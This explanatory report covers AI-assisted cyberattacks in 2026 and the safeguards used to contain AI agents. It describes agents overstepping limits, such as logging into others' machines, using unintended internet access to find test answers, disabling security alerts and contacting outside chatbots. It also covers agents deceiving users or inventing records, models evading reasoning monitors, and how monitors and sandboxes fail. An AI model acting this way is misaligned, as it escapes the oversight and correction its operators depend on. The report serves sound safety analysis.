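VulnCheck's figures come from its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Google's are in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), and CISA's are in NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). The totals differ so much because each organisation has its own standard of evidence.

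Garrity concluded at mid-year that AI's effect on attacks had been "real but modest", though he warned it was too early to be sure. He counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If the mid-November total uses the same method, the pace since the end of June has been nearly 200 a month, which makes his conclusion look weaker.

Attacks on flaws that had no fix yet rose only from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Google's researchers think most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes and warnings into working attacks. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's listing to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Flaws that AI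 had found were no more likely than others to be exploited. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

However, these figures are a poor measure of damage. Clubic describes the sabotage of refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, which France blames on an Iranian military unit. That attack would add only one or two entries to a count of exploited flaws, the same as a failed attempt on a blog. The figures also leave out attackers who log in with credentials they have stolen or found. Most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' break-ins began with stolen credentials, and a password left in a public file has no CVE. The share of flaws exploited could therefore stay at 1.4% while attacks like those in India multiplied.

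### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, seemed likely to cause a disaster. About 73% of PHP installations were running old versions that no longer received fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found the flaws, though PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

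Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, as Constantin reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). One reason was a common protection that moves a program's contents around in memory, so attackers cannot easily predict where anything is. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said many of the attack programs in circulation were written with AI and did not work reliably.

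Later that month, the security company Dream reported that Chinese hackers had combined the PHP flaws with another flaw to break into 25 servers, some of which allegedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government (TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026)). If Dream is right, the flaws helped skilled attackers reach valuable targets. But access to capable AI does not make every attack easy. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by the end of the month, even though the flaws were public, there were many targets and plenty of people were trying.

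### What defenders gain

Defenders are using the same tools on a large scale. NDTV reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft's count of flaws that require users to install updates rose from 1,209 to 4,265. Garrity expects that access to stronger models will help defenders more than attackers for now, because software makers can search their own products for flaws first.

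But a fix protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its publication. Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready has also become riskier. Other researchers have independently found flaws in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, that AI tools had already reported. Its developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

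Large software makers gain the most from this. A more secure version of Chrome doesn't help a small company whose staff left a payment key in a public file.

### Whether anyone can check that an agent did it

An AI company can see what its own customers' agents do, but not what criminals do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own machines. Stolen keys also make attackers harder to identify, because the attack appears to come from the key's rightful owner. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using only other people's keys.

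Outsiders sometimes infer AI use from the style of an attacker's code. In November 2026, Hackaday reported on a finding that a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continued access, appeared to have been written with AI. Even if it was, a person may have planned and run the attack, using a chatbot only to write the program.

Some of Anthropic's 2026 cases are easier to check than its 2025 report. Anthropic published technical traces for several of them, and Microsoft had already described one method the Russian-speaking group used, which was to deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks took place, but the claim that Claude did much of the work still depends on Anthropic's records. CERT-In did its own forensic work on the Indian campaign, so its account does not depend on an AI company's claims, but it gives outsiders little detail to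 test.

The Hugging Face intrusion is far better documented than any of these campaigns because investigators could read the agents' transcripts. Criminals have no reason to share theirs, so the public evidence will usually show what they stole more clearly than how much of the work their agents did.

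## Whether safeguards are keeping pace

The quality-control view depends on fixes that work now and will keep working as agents become more capable. Engineers rely mainly on five safeguards. Narrow permissions and isolation limit what an agent can reach, human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, monitoring can stop the agent from continuing after one, and backups help people repair the damage.

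### Permissions and isolation

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, limits the damage an agent can do regardless of why it goes wrong. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete the data, whether it has misread a request, followed an attacker's instructions or knowingly broken a rule.

In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that noticed something it had been using was missing. Without a good reason, the model began logging in to other machines to look around. It got into its user's machines, but tried and failed to get into other employees'. OpenAI judged the episode low in severity. The model could have got into many more machines if its user had been an administrator with access to everyone's.

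However, many useful jobs need broad access. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent might use that access to exploit one of the flaws, move through the company's systems and expose private data. Forgotten credentials are another weakness, as PocketOS discovered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists cuts to "standing privileges" (permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them) among the company's repairs after the Hugging Face intrusion.

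Isolating an agent should protect outsiders even if it looks for a way out, but few isolated systems are completely cut off. During a test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to search GitHub for the answers, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

After the July intrusion, OpenAI removed some of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept others for logging, measurement and logins. It then had its own agents attack what was left, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service with limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since installed fixes and tightened its network. It said publicly that complete isolation is not yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs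 an outside connection (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

The search used hundreds of billions of tokens, which few of OpenAI's customers could afford. Most customers also could not isolate their agents, since an agent that answers email, for example, has to be online.

### Approval and backups

Approval works only if the person reads and understands the request. Suppose a developer's agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer will see a dangerous request about once every ten working days, and may by then have approval fatigue and be clicking "yes" without reading. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code turned approvals off about twice as often as new users. This is indirect evidence of approval fatigue, but the experienced users may instead have had good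 reason to trust the agent, and the data don't measure how many dangerous requests people let through.

Approving an agent's actions is more manageable if it asks only about irreversible ones. If 0.8% of its calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that made 1,000 calls would interrupt its user 8 times instead of 1,000. But it is hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. The deletion at PocketOS would have looked reversible to anyone who thought the company kept its backups somewhere else.

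Backups work regardless of why the agent went wrong. They resolved most of the confirmed deletions in ordinary use, and a more skilled agent still cannot destroy copies it has no way to access.

Backups are much less useful against damage that nobody notices. If a company keeps nightly copies for 30 days and an agent starts writing false records, someone has to notice within 30 days, or every remaining copy will contain false records. This is a realistic concern. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which other agents try to provoke misconduct in the company's models. Some of the models invented replacements for lost records without telling the user.

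### Monitoring

A monitor looks for signs of misconduct in an agent's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. In the system OpenAI introduced after the intrusion, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

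False alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor. Suppose 100 of a million runs involve misconduct, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the other runs. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, so only about one alarm in 106 will be real. People who check these alarms can tire of them, just as developers tire of approving commands.

Speed also matters. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most urgent alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. At the average pace of the July intrusion, agents would take about 160 actions in that hour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said after the summer's incidents that relying on detection alone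 after the fact "will not be enough".

An agent can also disable a monitor by mistake. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off.

Monitoring may be getting less effective just as companies are relying on it more. AISI reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks monitors that can see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but only for now.

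### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the fullest outside examination of these safeguards. METR investigated whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored agents.

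METR divided the question into means (the harmful actions agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

On means, agents' weakness at stealth partly offset their engineering skill. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

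The evidence on whether agents had the opportunity to cause harm was mixed. Companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. METR's *Progress Report* describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that models of that time would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because the models had to write out their reasoning to do difficult work. That protection lasts only as long as models need to plan in writing and the writing reflects what they do.

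Overall, METR judged that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. The July intrusion fits this judgement reasonably well. Hundreds of agents worked together for days on something OpenAI had not authorised, though OpenAI had started the agents and could stop their runs once it looked.

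METR's reassurance about shutting agents down is also old for this field. The assessment period ended in mid-March 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

#### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions.

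| Source of the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR scored each of the 44 cases for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. That is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a person's approval. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases "if applied".

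That condition matters. OpenAI had software that could have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face break-in, but did not run it on the tests involved.

The catalogue also contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it was likely to show that monitoring can catch them. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The numbers do not show which company's agents behave worst. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes detailed descriptions of its models' misconduct.

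#### The limits of a voluntary exercise

Any company could withdraw from METR's exercise without the public knowing, until it approved its private information for release. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

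METR acknowledges that needing the companies' cooperation affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies had no power to approve or block the report, as they had with some of METR's earlier work. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules about disclosure next time.

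### What OpenAI changed after the intrusion

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Besides the intrusion, the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that its safety rules treat as especially dangerous. It now required stronger sandboxes and a network in which an agent could not reach the internet through a single compromised service.

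A month later, on 20 September, another model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access during training, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI has confirmed the episode, which also appears in California's lawsuit. The company later said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

Another failure occurred despite two months of repairs, but one of OpenAI's own monitors detected it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In July, OpenAI had taken eight days to notice any sign that led it to the attack.

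OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Models that need to practise browsing now use a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not explained what would be good enough. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. These changes protect outsiders during training and testing, but they do not restrict the agents that customers use, most of which need the internet for their tasks.

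OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages for a model: research in sandboxes, practical use by staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits built into its products. This order is sensible, but it means that OpenAI depends most on a model's good behaviour when the model has the widest access.

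OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. If three layers each missed 10% of harmful actions independently, one harmful action in 1,000 would get past all of them. If the same skill helps an agent get past every layer, the share could be much closer to one in ten. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Defenders built on similar models may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

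#### A way to stop agents quickly

In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping agents, described in its *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, the software starts refusing all further requests from the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

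This corrects a weakness, because OpenAI no longer has to trust each research team's code to shut down properly. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system decides to intervene, and the PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds. A stop order also cuts off the model but may not end the program around it, so a command already running might finish. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

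Every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. How much protection this adds depends on how demanding the reviewers are. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

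### Whether incidents have become rarer

There is little public evidence that incidents have become less frequent since the summer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which an internal model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and everything they missed was minor. This is encouraging, but the company had seen those failures before it built the safeguards, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test. The replay also did not measure how often the model misbehaved.

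Nobody can simply compare the number of disclosures before and after the repairs either, because OpenAI set up its voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment only on 16 September. The system, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, began with six reports covering the previous six months.

OpenAI says even its private records are hard to compare, because staff give each new model different work, monitors miss some misconduct, and a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next. Rare failures also take a long time to measure.

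Fixed tests avoid some of these problems, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz interprets this as falling behind, because he expects alignment to get harder and the tests to become more misleading. Tests could also make models look less safe than they are. In one study, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

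Anthropic measured an 85% fall in attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 to get round instructions, which remains the best sign of progress. The result comes from simulated situations, so it still needs support from a falling rate in ordinary work.

### Auditors, regulators and insurers

Outside pressure could make companies apply safeguards they would otherwise neglect. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls and outside audits. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's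 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside groups that the company has already let in: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

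The terms are stricter in some ways than those of METR's spring exercise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. But Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give assessors the same access as employees.

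The European Commission has stronger powers, but so far it has only asked for information. It plans formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, though the AI Act's exemptions for research may complicate cases that began in tests.

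Britain is considering rules on reporting AI incidents. Its testing of AI models has depended partly on American cooperation. In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The British government says it has since worked with the White House to keep its access.

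Insurers can reward good safeguards with cheaper cover, or refuse to pay for the consequences of bad ones. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI.

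Even these policies may not cover an agent's mistake. They are usually written for intrusions, but at PocketOS the company's own agent used a valid credential. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) also warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. A firm that knows it is not covered has more reason to limit its agents. But an exclusion does little to help other people the agent harms, especially if the firm cannot afford to compensate them.

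### Which safeguards hold against a more capable agent

Safeguards enforced by a separate system that the agent cannot alter are more durable than those that rely on the agent being unskilled, honest or obedient.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Likely effect of a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Storage that the agent cannot reach | Little, except that hidden errors may last longer than the clean copies |
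| A cap on total spending | Enforcement by the bank or payment company | Little |
| Least privilege | No stray credentials or flaws within reach | Weaker, because the agent is better at finding them |
| Sandbox | No open connection or unknown flaw | Weaker, unless defenders find the flaws first |
| Human approval | A person who understands the request | Weaker, as the work becomes longer and harder to follow |
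| Monitoring | Visible signs of misconduct | Weaker if models reveal less, though monitors improve too |
| Training and instructions | The agent's obedience | Uncertain, since results differ between models and tests |

The two most durable safeguards protect against deletion and overspending. A company can use them now to keep those losses survivable, even if its agents become much more capable without behaving any better. Neither safeguard helps when an agent leaks private data or breaks into someone else's computer. Preventing that damage depends on safeguards that tend to weaken as agents become more capable, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

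People are also checking a smaller share of the work. Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a letter from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister reported by Inc. Russia (2026). AISI's leaders warn that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and missed errors could affect the next generation of models. AISI has no reliable evidence that existing safeguards will keep more powerful systems under control. It plans to propose voluntary monitoring standards within weeks.
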